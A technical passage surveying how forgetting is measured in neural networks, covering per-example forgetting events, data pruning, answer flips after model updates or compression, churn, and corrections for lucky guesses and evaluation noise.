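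| CIFAR-10 photographs | 31.3% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 7.6% | 8% |

The first three unforgettable shares include only images that were unforgettable in all five training runs, so the share in any single run would be higher. The scrambled digits all had their pixels rearranged in the same way, so they formed one task, not a sequence of tasks. Scrambling made the digits harder because it broke up the local patterns, such as the bar of a 7, that the network relied on.

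More than two-thirds of the CIFAR-10 photographs were forgotten in at least one run, or never learned, but most of this forgetting was temporary, and the network finished with a test error of only 4%.

The most forgotten photographs tended to look unusual for their class, while the unforgettable ones were easy to recognise, such as a plane against a clear sky. To test whether unusual examples have higher counts, Toneva and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 images random wrong labels. These images became the most forgotten, and none was unforgettable. The same images had far fewer forgetting events with their original labels, so the wrong labels must have caused the difference.

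CIFAR-100 already contained mistakes of this kind. Its 36 most forgotten images all appeared more than once in the training set under different labels. One picture was labelled both "girl" and "baby", and another both "mouse" and "shrew". A network that gives one answer per picture must get one copy wrong whenever it learns the other copy's label.

### Are the counts due to chance?

Images that are forgotten often in one training run tend to be forgotten often in another, even though the runs differ in their random starting weights and in the order of the data. Toneva and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.892 between the counts from pairs of runs on CIFAR-10, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 would be expected if forgetting events fell on images at random. When they added up each image's counts from five runs and compared them with the total from five others, the correlation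 rose to 0.976.

This rise is what we would expect if each image had a stable tendency to be forgotten and each run added independent noise. In that case, the correlation between sums of five runs would be

(5 × 0.892) / (1 + 4 × 0.892) = 0.976

They also estimated how much forgetting would occur if the network's weights changed without it learning anything. They started a second network from the same weights and, at every step, applied a shuffled version of the first network's gradient to it. The steps were statistically similar to real ones but had no useful direction. In the second network, images had at most two forgetting events and usually averaged fewer than one.

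A weakness of this control is that a network whose weights change at random probably classifies few images correctly, so it has few to forget. The agreement between runs is better evidence that the counts are not mostly noise.

The more often the network forgot an image, the further the image's score for the right class tended to fall below its score for the class the network chose instead (a rank correlation of −0.74), so the most forgotten images were not just borderline cases.

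Rankings that agree closely overall can still be wrong about individual images. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, trained the same network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and calculated several measures of difficulty for each image, including the number of forgetting events. They averaged each measure over five runs and compared the resulting ranking with one from five other runs. The typical image moved by 1,500 to 5,000 places, or 3% to 10% of the collection, depending on the measure, and 5% to 20% of images switched between the easier and harder halves. Researchers can therefore use these measures to compare large groups of images, but a single image's exact rank is unreliable.

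### Removing examples from the training data

Toneva and colleagues reasoned that training might not require the images a network never forgets. On CIFAR-10, removing the least forgotten 30% left test accuracy about the same, and removing 35% lowered it by less than 0.2 percentage points. Removing images at random lowered accuracy much sooner. They also removed 5,000 images at a time from different parts of the forgetting ranking. Accuracy fell more when the removed images had been forgotten more often, except at the very top of the ranking, where some images seemed to hurt training more than they helped, perhaps partly because they were mislabeled.

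The main drawback of the method is that a researcher has to train a network before learning which data it could have done without. The ranking was already useful after 25 of the 200 epochs and changed little after 75. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed an even earlier measure called EL2N, which does not track changes at all. It measures how far the network's probabilities are from the right answer at one point in training:

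EL2N = average over runs of the length of (predicted probabilities − right answer)

Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct, so the right answer is (1, 0, 0). If the network gives probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the difference is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and its length is √0.14, or about 0.37. If it gives (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the length is about 1.21.

Paul and colleagues calculated EL2N after 20 epochs and removed the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. The EL2N ranking agreed closely with the ranking by forgetting events and worked about as well for choosing images. Kirsch replicated this result in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?* (2023), but could not replicate a claim that another score, based on the size of each example's gradient, worked before any training. A software bug had loaded trained weights in place of the random starting ones, and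 Paul and colleagues corrected their paper.

Paul and colleagues averaged EL2N over ten runs and found this essential for good results. Ten runs of 20 epochs take as much training as one full run of 200 epochs, but only a tenth of the training needed to average forgetting counts over ten full runs.

Later tests suggest that choosing images this way has a fairly small benefit. In *Data Pruning*, Freese and Theunissen (2026) removed about 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images with almost no loss of accuracy, using either forgetting events or EL2N to choose them. The resulting network was only about two percentage points more accurate than one trained after the same number of images had been removed at random. Much of the saving was therefore possible because the dataset contained more images than the network needed.

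When Freese and Theunissen removed nearly all the images, removing them by either ranking worked worse than removing them at random. They suggest that an image can be redundant only while similar images remain. A network trained only on odd-looking planes may never learn what an ordinary one looks like. This may also be why Toneva and colleagues could remove only 80% of MNIST even though over 90% of it was unforgettable.

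Wrong labels are a more serious problem for this method. Mislabelled images have the most forgetting events, so removing the least forgotten images first keeps the mislabelled ones until last. If a fifth of the labels are wrong and those images all rank highest, removing 60% of the collection leaves a training set in which half the labels are wrong. In Freese and Theunissen's experiments with heavy label noise, accuracy collapsed. Removing the most forgotten images first avoided the collapse and initially improved accuracy.

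The count also can't rank the images that a network never forgets. *Unifying Dataset Pruning and Distillation for Efficient Large-scale Compression* (2025) describes a larger collection in which about 110,000 images had no forgetting events, so choosing the "easiest" 10,000 meant picking at random from those.

### A property of the data?

Toneva and colleagues concluded that forgetting counts reflect properties of the data more than accidents of training. The counts agreed between runs, and many of the same images were unforgettable for both a small, simple network and a much deeper one. A third, larger network still performed nearly as well as possible when trained without the 30% of CIFAR-10 that the deeper network had forgotten least. Paul and colleagues made a similar claim for EL2N, because scores from one network design worked just as well for choosing training images for another.

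These tests are lenient, though, because two designs can disagree about many images and still agree on which large group is safe to remove. Kwok and colleagues found that about 85% of the variation across their difficulty measures lay along a single common scale, which supports the idea that difficulty is shared across designs. But the scores of many images also changed with the network's design. For most of the measures, the scores of eight carefully chosen images were enough to tell which of two designs had produced them.

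The number of forgotten examples can depend even more heavily on the model. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, trained three models to find names of people, places and organisations in news text, and biological terms in scientific text. The models were BERT, the same network without pretraining, and a bi-LSTM, an older design that reads a sentence in both directions. The table shows how many of its learned examples each model later forgot at least once.

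| Model | News text | Scientific text |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-LSTM | 78% | 99% |
| BERT without pretraining | 10% | 26% |
| Pretrained BERT | 3% | 17% |

All three models used the same data, so the data alone can't explain these differences. The clearest comparison is between the two versions of BERT, which differ only in pretraining. The bi-LSTM also used a different loss and trained for longer (100 epochs), which gave it more chances to forget.

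Tänzer and colleagues' results do not show that the models forgot different examples. A pretrained model might forget far fewer examples than an untrained one even if the same examples are hardest for both. To test this, we need to compare the records of individual examples across runs and designs.

Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, did this for two pretrained image networks. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, which builds up its view of an image from small patches, and DeiT-Small is a vision transformer. They fine-tuned both on scans of the retina and on photographs of 200 bird species, ten times each, and tested every training image at the end of each epoch. They then fitted a forgetting rate to each image's record and calculated how well the rankings agreed:

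| Images | Two runs of ResNet-18 | Two runs of DeiT-Small | One run of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Birds | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Plain counts of forgetting events gave similar agreement between runs of the same network, from 0.37 to 0.56. An image's tendency to be forgotten therefore partly carries over between runs, and less so between network designs. The gap between designs remained when Daga and Ramu cut all the runs to the same length, although the two networks also used different batch sizes on the bird images.

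An earlier version of the study reported almost no agreement between runs because it matched images by their position in the training set. Each run had used a different selection of images in a different order, so most of the comparisons were between unrelated images. Matching the images by file name corrected the error.

The new correlations are still well below the 0.892 that Toneva and colleagues found. Several differences between the studies could contribute to this gap. Daga and Ramu started with pretrained networks and trained them for at most 50 epochs. More than half of the images were never forgotten once learned, so the ranking of the others depended on only a few forgetting events per image. Daga and Ramu also correlated ranks, while Toneva and colleagues correlated the counts themselves, which gives more weight to images with very high counts.

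Toneva and colleagues' conclusion therefore needs qualifying. Almost any network is likely to forget certain images, especially mislabelled ones. For most other images, the count depends on the kind of network and how it is trained, as well as on the image itself.

### Forgetting and relearning

Daga and Ramu now recommend counting forgetting events. They had hoped to describe forgetting with a curve like the one Ebbinghaus drew for human memory, in which retention falls quickly at first and then levels off. Memory only declines in that curve, but fewer than 1% of the images in their records were learned and then lost for good. Nearly all the others were either retained or forgotten and relearned, so the fitted forgetting rate mainly separated images that were ever forgotten from those that never were.

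Among the images that the networks forgot at least once, a correctly classified image had a 2% to 5% chance of being misclassified at the next epoch. A misclassified image had a 47% to 70% chance of being classified correctly again at the next epoch. At those rates, an image stays misclassified for only about 1.4 to 2.1 epochs on average.

Daga and Ramu tried a training schedule based on spaced repetition, a study technique in which people review material just as they are about to forget it. The schedule showed the network the most easily forgotten images more often, in the most extreme version up to 28 times as often as the least easily forgotten. They made 48 comparisons of this and other schedules with drawing images uniformly, and none showed a reliable gain in accuracy or in a related score. Daga and Ramu suggest that the extra practice had little to repair because the networks usually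 recovered forgotten images on their own. But they ran each schedule only three times, which was enough to detect a difference of about four percentage points but nothing smaller, so a modest benefit remains possible.

### Is this catastrophic forgetting?

Daga and Ramu write that forgetting between tasks and forgetting within a single run "share a name and little else". Their experiments used one task and kept every image in the training data, and most lapses were brief.

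Toneva and colleagues see a closer relation, and they tested it by presenting ordinary data in sequence. They divided 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at random into two halves and trained a network on them alternately, switching every 20 epochs. Although both halves contained the same kinds of images, the network lost some accuracy on the second half while it trained on the first. Some of this drop may have been a loss of memorised answers, since a network usually does better on the images it is training on than on other, similar images.

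Toneva and colleagues then divided the images into 5,000 "unforgettable" ones, with no forgetting events, and 5,000 "forgettable" ones, with at least one. When the network trained on the unforgettable group, its accuracy on the forgettable group fell more sharply than in the random split. When it trained on the forgettable group, it lost very little accuracy on the unforgettable one. They suggest that the forgettable images "support" the others. A network that can recognise an oddly angled truck can probably recognise an ordinary one too, so the result reflects generalization as well as memory.

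This experiment suggests that the counts are relevant to catastrophic forgetting, because the images a network had occasionally forgotten during ordinary training were also the ones it forgot most readily once they were no longer in the training data. The experiment used groups of 5,000 images from one collection, so it does not show that a single image's count predicts whether the network will forget that image when it trains on a later task. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) introduced a separate measure that addresses this more directly by recording when a network forgets each example during later training on other data.

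## What does counting by example show that average accuracy hides?

Toneva and colleagues followed training examples through a single run. To compare a language model's answers to test questions before and after an update, Harmon and colleagues sort each question into one of four groups:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | Kept | Lost |
| **Wrong before** | Gained | Still wrong |

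Three measures follow from this table:

- share lost (F) = lost ÷ all questions
- share gained (G) = gained ÷ all questions
- retention = kept ÷ (kept + lost)

Harmon and colleagues call F "forgetting" and G "backward transfer". G differs from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's backward transfer (BWT), which is a net change in accuracy and can be negative.

### What the two accuracies reveal about losses

Accuracy before the update is the share kept plus F. Accuracy afterwards is the share kept plus G. Subtracting one from the other gives

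accuracy after − accuracy before = G − F

An unchanged accuracy therefore means only that the model gained as many answers as it lost. The two accuracies do set limits on F, however. A model can only lose answers that it had right, so F can't be larger than the accuracy before. Every lost answer is wrong afterwards, so F can't be larger than the error rate after the update. And because G can't be negative, F must be at least as large as any fall in accuracy. Together, these limits are

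max(0, before − after) ≤ F ≤ min(before, 1 − after)

Any value in this range is possible. If a model scores 70% both times, F can be anything from 0 to 30%. If its accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, F is between 10% and 40%. The range is narrow only for a model that gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. For example, if a model scores 95% both times, F is at most 5%.

Here are two invented models that take the same test of 1,000 questions:

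| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 700 | 700 |
| Kept | 680 | 550 |
| Lost | 20 | 150 |
| Gained | 20 | 150 |
| Right after | 700 | 700 |
| Retention | 97.1% | 78.6% |

Their accuracies are identical at both tests, but model B lost more than seven times as many answers.

In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights, on 256 medical exam questions. They then tested it on 512 questions from each of four other tasks, which covered science, common sense and arithmetic. Averaged over two training runs, the model went from right to wrong on about 73 of the 2,048 questions (3.56%) and from wrong to right on about 74 (3.61%). These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points.

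Accuracy can also rise substantially while a model starts to fail problems it used to solve. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, compared OpenR1-7B, a model fine-tuned for reasoning, with the model it was built from. On a test of olympiad problems, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 56.6%, but OpenR1-7B failed some problems that the original model had solved. These made up 9.2% of the test (F), or more than a fifth of the problems the original model had solved.

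### Dividing by all questions or by the right ones

F divides the lost answers by all the questions, and retention considers only the questions that were right at the start. The two are related by

1 − retention = F ÷ accuracy before

The choice can reverse or create a difference between models. Li and colleagues tested three sizes of S1.1, another family of models fine-tuned for reasoning, on the olympiad problems. Their published figures are enough to work out G and retention:

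| Weights | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | F | G | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 18.7% | 11.7% | 11.1% | 4.1% | 41% |
| 3 billion | 29.8% | 24.7% | 12.4% | 7.3% | 58% |
| 7 billion | 40.4% | 42.2% | 10.5% | 12.3% | 74% |

The three models had similar values of F, but the smallest lost 59% of the answers it had right, while the largest lost only 26%. The smallest model's F looks moderate because it had so few correct answers to begin with. Harmon and colleagues therefore report their measure of forgetting alongside a ceiling, the most the model could have lost given how much it knew at the start.

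Retention has its own weaknesses. If a model had only 20 answers right before its update, losing one lowers retention by five percentage points. Two models' retention scores also cover different questions, because a stronger model usually gets harder questions right, perhaps only barely. A stricter comparison would use only the questions that both models had right before their updates.

### Model updates

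Engineers have a similar problem when they replace one version of a model with another. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defines churn as the share of examples on which two models give different answers. When there are two possible answers, churn equals F + G. When there are more, it also includes examples where one wrong answer replaced another.

Suppose the old model has an accuracy of 90% and the new one 91%. In the best case, the new model keeps every right answer and corrects 1% of the examples, so churn is 1%. In the worst case, it corrects 10% of the examples but gets wrong another 9% that the old model got right, so churn is 19%. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues prove in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) that churn can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. They also point out that two imperfect models may agree on every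 example, so test accuracy doesn't determine churn.

Churn matters even to a developer who cares only about average accuracy, because it makes a change in accuracy harder to measure. In the best case above, every disagreement favours the new model, and Cormier and colleagues calculate that labelling ten disagreements is enough to show that it is better. In the worst case, only 10 in 19 favour it, and the developer needs to label almost 1,000. The same applies to models A and B. When the net change is close to zero, the standard error of the change in accuracy is approximately

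√((F + G) ÷ number of questions)

This is about 0.6 percentage points for model A and 1.7 for model B, so the finding of no change is much less certain for model B.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call a lost answer a negative flip and a gained one a positive flip, so their negative flip rate is F. They compared two copies of ResNet-152, a large image network, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, but they gave different answers on 10.4% of the test images. Because the accuracies are equal, F and G are equal. Yan and colleagues put F at 5.2%, half of 10.4%, which assumes that the two copies never gave different wrong answers to the same image.

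A better model can still produce negative flips. Replacing AlexNet, a much older network, with ResNet-152 greatly reduced the error rate but still lost about 3% of the answers. F can also fall without any gain in accuracy. When Yan and colleagues retrained a smaller network, ResNet-18, from a new random start, F was 6.44%. They then trained the new network to imitate the old one's outputs, with extra weight on images the old one had right. This reduced F to 2.35%, while the new network's error rate rose from 30.3% to 30.5%.

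To compare updates at different levels of accuracy, they also divide F by the value it would have if the two models' errors were unrelated:

relative negative flip rate = F ÷ (accuracy before × error rate after)

For the ordinary retraining of ResNet-18, F would be about 21.1% if the errors were unrelated, so the relative rate is 30.5%. The networks made more errors on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. F was higher there, at 7.77%, but the relative rate was almost the same, at 31.9%, so most of the difference in F came from the higher error rates.

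A network trained from a new random start has not forgotten anything, since it never had the old network's knowledge. We can't distinguish this case from an update that damages existing weights from F alone, so to interpret F as forgetting, we also need to know that the new model was trained from the old one. Yan and colleagues also found negative flips when they fine-tuned the old network on more data.

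### Compressed models

Compression also changes a network's weights, though there may be no new data to learn. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tested six schemes for quantization, which stores a model's weights, and sometimes its activations, with fewer bits. Accuracy on seven benchmarks stayed within two percentage points of the original, yet in all but the mildest scheme many answers, up to 13.6%, changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This figure is F + G, so it is not directly comparable with F or with the negative flip rate.

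Dutta and colleagues believed they were the first to identify such flips in compressed models. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, notes some earlier work, including a 2019 study of which examples compression makes a network forget and a 2021 measure of how often a compressed model gives the same answer as the original.

On a test with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a changed wrong answer may become right or move to one of two other wrong options. Losses and gains still nearly cancel, which Dutta and colleagues explain by the margin, the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. In a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the average margin was 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones, so wrong answers were easier to change. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers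 and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

Those rates don't guarantee that gains equal losses. If a third of the changed wrong answers became right, the two would be equal only at an accuracy of about 47%. A more accurate model would need a larger share to become right. Dutta and colleagues report that the share is typically above a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely.

They also found that models with many flips did worse in open-ended conversations, as judged by GPT-4, even though their benchmark accuracy had barely changed. This suggests that flips can be a sign of damage that doesn't show up in a multiple-choice score.

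### Changes too small to flip an answer

Like accuracy, a count of flips leaves out any change that keeps an answer right. But it counts a question with two options as forgotten even if the probability of the right answer falls only from 0.51 to 0.49. Graded measures avoid this cutoff by recording how much the loss on each example rises.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, measured forgetting by the rise in log perplexity, the average loss per token. They fine-tuned the language model OLMo-7B separately on 85 tasks and measured the rise on each of 141,876 documents from its pretraining data. Flips can't be counted on these documents, because a document has no single right answer, but the rise in loss can still be measured. For instruction data with a limited set of possible answers, they also counted the answers that were right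 before fine-tuning and wrong afterwards.

Averaging a graded measure such as loss can also hide changes that cancel out. If the loss rises by 0.3 on one document and falls by 0.3 on another, the average stays the same. Dutta and colleagues point out that perplexity has this weakness. Adding symmetric random noise to a model's log probabilities leaves its perplexity about the same, even though the text it generates gets worse.

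One alternative is to measure the distance between the model's probabilities before and after the update. Distances are never negative, so they can't cancel out. One such distance, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If three options go from (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), the total variation is 0.1. Dutta and colleagues use KL divergence, which averages the log of the ratio of old to new probability, weighted by the old probabilities.

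Felicio tested how well both distances predict changed choices in 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. The share of positions where the most probable next token changed was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. That share also grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, but the conversion factor varied fourfold between models and texts. These copies had not learned new material, so the ratio for total variation may not hold after fine-tuning. Both distances treat a move towards the right answer the same as a move away from it, so neither can separate F from G.

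### Counting over many checkpoints

A comparison of two versions misses answers that the model learned and lost in between. Li and colleagues saved eight versions, or checkpoints, of each model during training. They counted the questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly, then subtracted those that the last checkpoint answered correctly:

temporal forgetting score = share ever correct − final accuracy

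The last checkpoint of Qwen2.5-7B, trained by reinforcement learning, solved 39.7% of the olympiad problems, but 58.7% were solved by at least one checkpoint. The score is the difference, 19.0%. The abstract describes such scores, which ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%, as shares of the final errors, but in the published tables they are shares of all questions. As a share of final errors, the 19.0% would be 31.5%.

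The share of questions ever answered correctly includes lucky guesses and can only grow as researchers add checkpoints. The score of 56.1% came from a science test with four options per question. A program that guessed at random at eight checkpoints would be right at least once on about 90% of the questions and right at the last checkpoint on 25%. Its score would therefore be about 65%, even though it had learned nothing that it could forget.

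*ForgetBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models through successive rounds of edits to their knowledge, instead uses temporal consistency, the share of correct answers that are still correct at the next check. In the ten-epoch record from the discussion of forgetting events (0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1), five of the six correct answers are followed by another check. Three of those five are still correct at that check, so temporal consistency is 60%. Adding more rounds does not automatically raise or lower this figure, but a longer interval between checks can lower it, because it allows more training to disturb the answers.

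### Are test questions interchangeable?

Harmon and colleagues argue that average accuracy treats the questions in a benchmark as interchangeable. They accept this for a test such as recognising pictures of cats, where each picture tests much the same skill, but not for a test of facts. A programmer who needs the syntax for a particular cloud service gains nothing if the model has forgotten it but learned a rule of NumPy, a library for numerical computing.

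One objection is that most test questions are a sample from a much larger set. Suppose a model answers 70% of a random sample of three-digit additions correctly both before and after an update, but gets different sums wrong each time. Its chance of getting a new sum of the same kind right is still about 70%. The test was meant to estimate the model's skill at addition, and that skill has not measurably changed. Dutta and colleagues concede that accuracy alone may be enough when the model's intended use closely matches the benchmark.

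This reply holds if future questions cover the same mix of subjects as the test, and if it doesn't matter which answers are wrong. The first condition matters when losses are concentrated in one subject. If model B lost 150 answers in history and gained 150 in algebra, the unchanged average would mislead a history student. Separate averages for each subject would reveal the loss, which is partly why Harmon and colleagues divide their benchmarks into nearly 100 parts. But a subject's average can still hide the loss of individual facts.

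The second condition fails when people or other software already depend on particular answers. Losing those answers then does harm even if the test measures a single skill. Yan and colleagues give the example of photo-management software that starts to mislabel old pictures it used to get right. The user may see this as a step backwards even if the new version makes fewer mistakes overall. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, likewise argue that such reversals erode users' trust and make them less effective when working with the model.

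F is also limited here because it gives every lost answer the same weight. Losing the date of a minor battle counts as much as losing the correct dose of a common drug. In a test of skill, some lost answers will be borderline cases that could easily have stayed correct. Many benchmarks also mix facts with skills. A physics question may require both remembering a formula and doing a calculation, and a wrong answer does not show which failed.

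## How many of the lost answers are due to chance?

A language model that picks at random on a four-option question has a one in four chance of being right. If it picks the right answer before an update and a wrong one afterwards, the question counts as lost, although the model has forgotten nothing. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions lost this way and subtract it from the total share lost (F).

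### Correcting for lucky guesses

Their correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the k options at random, each with the same probability. On average, one guess in k is right and the other k − 1 are wrong, so there is one lucky guess for every k − 1 wrong answers. At an accuracy of a,

lucky guesses = (1 − a) ÷ (k − 1)

A model that scores 80% on four-option questions gets 20% wrong and another 6.7% right by lucky guessing, so it knows only 73.3% of the answers. Colasurdo and colleagues used this calculation to work out how many answers their model knew and could therefore forget. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with four options per question, the result was only 32.3%, which implies an accuracy of about 49%.

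A lucky guess becomes a lost answer only if the model gets the question wrong after the update. Harmon and colleagues therefore multiply the lucky guesses by the error rate at that point:

expected chance losses = (1 − accuracy before) ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Harmon and colleagues give the example of accuracy falling from 80% to 70% with four answer options. They take F to be 10%, the smallest value consistent with that fall. The expected chance losses are 0.20 ÷ 3 × 0.30 = 2%, which leaves 8%. However, they gave the result as "about 6%" in October 2025 and repeated that figure in the version published at the ICLR 2026 conference, although it does not follow from their formula.

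### What happens to the guesses after the update?

The formula applies the error rate for the whole test, 30% in this example, to the lucky guesses. But a model that guessed a question correctly will be wrong 75% of the time if it guesses again.

The difference is easiest to see when an update leaves the model's knowledge unchanged and it simply guesses afresh. The calculation for this case is our own, not Harmon and colleagues'. Each lucky guess now has a (k − 1) ÷ k chance of turning into a wrong answer, so

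chance losses = (1 − a) ÷ (k − 1) × (k − 1) ÷ k = (1 − a) ÷ k

These are the results for four options, when accuracy is the same before and after:

| Accuracy | Chance losses if the model guesses afresh | Chance losses by the published formula |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 18.75% | 18.75% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| 70% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
| 90% | 2.5% | 0.3% |

The two agree only at a score of 25%, where the model knows nothing, and, trivially, at a perfect score. At 70%, the published formula would count 4.5% of the answers as forgotten even if the model had forgotten none.

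Guessing can also hide real losses, because a model that forgets an answer may still guess it. Suppose that in the fall from 80% to 70%, the model learned nothing new and guessed again wherever it didn't know the answer. It would have known 73.3% of the answers before and 60% after, so it would have forgotten 13.3%. It would guess a quarter of those correctly, which leaves 10% as visible losses. Earlier lucky guesses that became wrong would add 5%, making F 15%. The published formula would reduce this to 13%, close to the true 13.3%, but only because the losses hidden by guessing nearly offset the lost lucky guesses that the formula fails to subtract.

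A model may repeat its earlier guesses after an update instead of guessing afresh. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *The Resolution Blind Spot*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to teach computer science in Chinese and tested it on 1,359 four-option questions. The original model scored 70.9%, so fresh guesses alone should have turned about 99 correct answers into wrong ones. One fine-tuned version lost only 50 in all. Zhang and Fan read each answer from the model's probabilities for the four letters, without random sampling, so a model that gave B a slightly higher probability before the update could easily choose B again.

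Other models may produce more chance losses than either formula predicts. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly and takes a test twice, it will on average get 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the questions right the first time and wrong the second. A model with the same accuracy that always repeats its answers will lose none. Accuracy and the number of options therefore don't determine how many losses are due to chance.

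Harmon and colleagues separately checked their correction by testing each model with at least three random seeds, the numbers that start the computer's random choices. For each pair of seeds, they kept only the questions on which the two runs agreed both before and after the update. The share of answers lost among these questions correlated strongly with their corrected measure across the parts of their benchmarks. This supports using the correction to compare benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the correction removes the right amount.

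Guessing has less effect if an answer counts as lost only when the model gets it right in two runs before further training and wrong in two runs after. A model that guesses independently each time on a four-option question has an 18.75% chance of being right in one run before and wrong in one run after, but only a 3.5% chance of meeting the two-run requirement.

### Testing the same model twice

The most direct way to find out how many answers change by chance is to test the unchanged model twice and count the answers that differ. Toneva and colleagues used a shuffled-gradient control for a similar purpose with training examples.

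Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable token. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses "prediction noise" for the variation between a model's answers to the same question, and "data noise" for the variation that comes from the choice of questions. Repeating a test can reveal prediction noise but not data noise, because every run uses the same questions.

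A model's answers can change between runs even at temperature zero. Computers round the result of each calculation, so (a + b) + c may differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the computer is processing. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, using 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. In the first four comparisons below, the model did not change. The last two used lower-precision arithmetic.

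| Difference from the first run | Flips (F + G) | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None (same command again) | 1.31% | +0.02 |
| Different software to run the model | 2.76% | +0.08 |
| One graphics processor in place of eight | 2.40% | +0.01 |
| A different type of processor | 2.73% | +0.14 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 8.71% | +0.04 |
| 8-bit attention calculations | 9.03% | −0.79 |

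Since losses and gains were nearly equal in the first four comparisons, F was between about 0.6% and 1.3%. Random sampling has a much larger effect. At a temperature of just 0.3, about 20% of the model's results on the MMLU-Pro benchmark flipped in each run.

The amount of noise also depends on the model. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) compared two runs of a group of models on 294 questions and found that 221 of 4,116 results (5.37%) flipped. The rate was zero for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 10.88% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so a control from one model can't replace a control from another. The paper also notes that two runs can't distinguish ordinary randomness from a temporary service fault during one of them.

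A simple way to use the control is to subtract its F from the F measured after the update, but this can miss real changes in questions that the model answered inconsistently. Suppose the model had a 50% chance of answering each of two questions correctly before an update, and afterwards always gets the first right and the second wrong. The expected F is 25%, the same as for two runs of the old model, even though the chance of a correct answer to the second question fell from 50% to zero.

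Asking each question many times gives a better estimate of the chance of success than asking it once. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, asked each question 20 times in each of two conditions and averaged the sizes of the changes in success rate. This average is positive even when nothing has changed, because random differences in either direction add to it. To estimate how much was noise, they repeatedly drew both sets of answers from the same condition and recalculated the average. They then subtracted the result from the original average.

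Twenty answers to a single question still give only a rough estimate of the model's chance of answering it correctly. If that chance is 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points, so a fall from ten correct answers to seven is weak evidence that the model has forgotten anything.

Noise inflates losses measured from a model's best past score, as it does with average forgetting (AF). *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) defines unrecovered loss as the gap between a model's best success rate on a question so far and its current one. Suppose the true rate stays at 50%, and researchers estimate it from 16 answers at each of eight checkpoints. The highest of the eight estimates will be about 18 percentage points too high on average, so an unchanged model will appear to have forgotten a good deal.

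One solution is to choose the best checkpoint using half of the answers and measure its success rate on the other half. Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues studied the questions on which performance got worse, they used one set of answers to select the questions and another to measure the change. Measuring retention requires the same precaution, because a model gets some questions right before an update by chance.

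### Prompts and training seeds

A model's answer can also depend on irrelevant details of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues put random made-up words before benchmark questions. GPT-4.1's average accuracy on MMLU-Pro did not change, but its success rate on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by 19.7 percentage points, after correction for noise. Even ten tokens of these words noticeably affected the two models they tested with short texts. They also cite earlier work in which adding a space to the end of a prompt changed a model's answer.

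Using the same prompt before and after an update doesn't fully solve this problem, because training can change how sensitive a model is to its prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and found that supervised fine-tuning barely changed its accuracy but made its answers considerably less stable when they added irrelevant text. A model that seems to have lost an answer with one prompt may therefore still give it with another. Harmon and colleagues saw much less apparent forgetting in specialised models after adding worked examples to the prompt, partly because the models then gave their answers in the expected format.

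The random seed used in training affects such things as the order of the training examples. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that language models fine-tuned with different seeds can have similar accuracy but give different answers, as Yan and colleagues' two image networks did.

If a model loses an answer with one training seed but not another, the loss may still be real. Repeated tests of the model that lost the answer can show that it consistently gets the question wrong. The result from the other seed shows only that the new training data did not make the loss inevitable. Retraining with different seeds is therefore necessary to draw conclusions about a training method or dataset, but not to decide whether a particular model has got worse.

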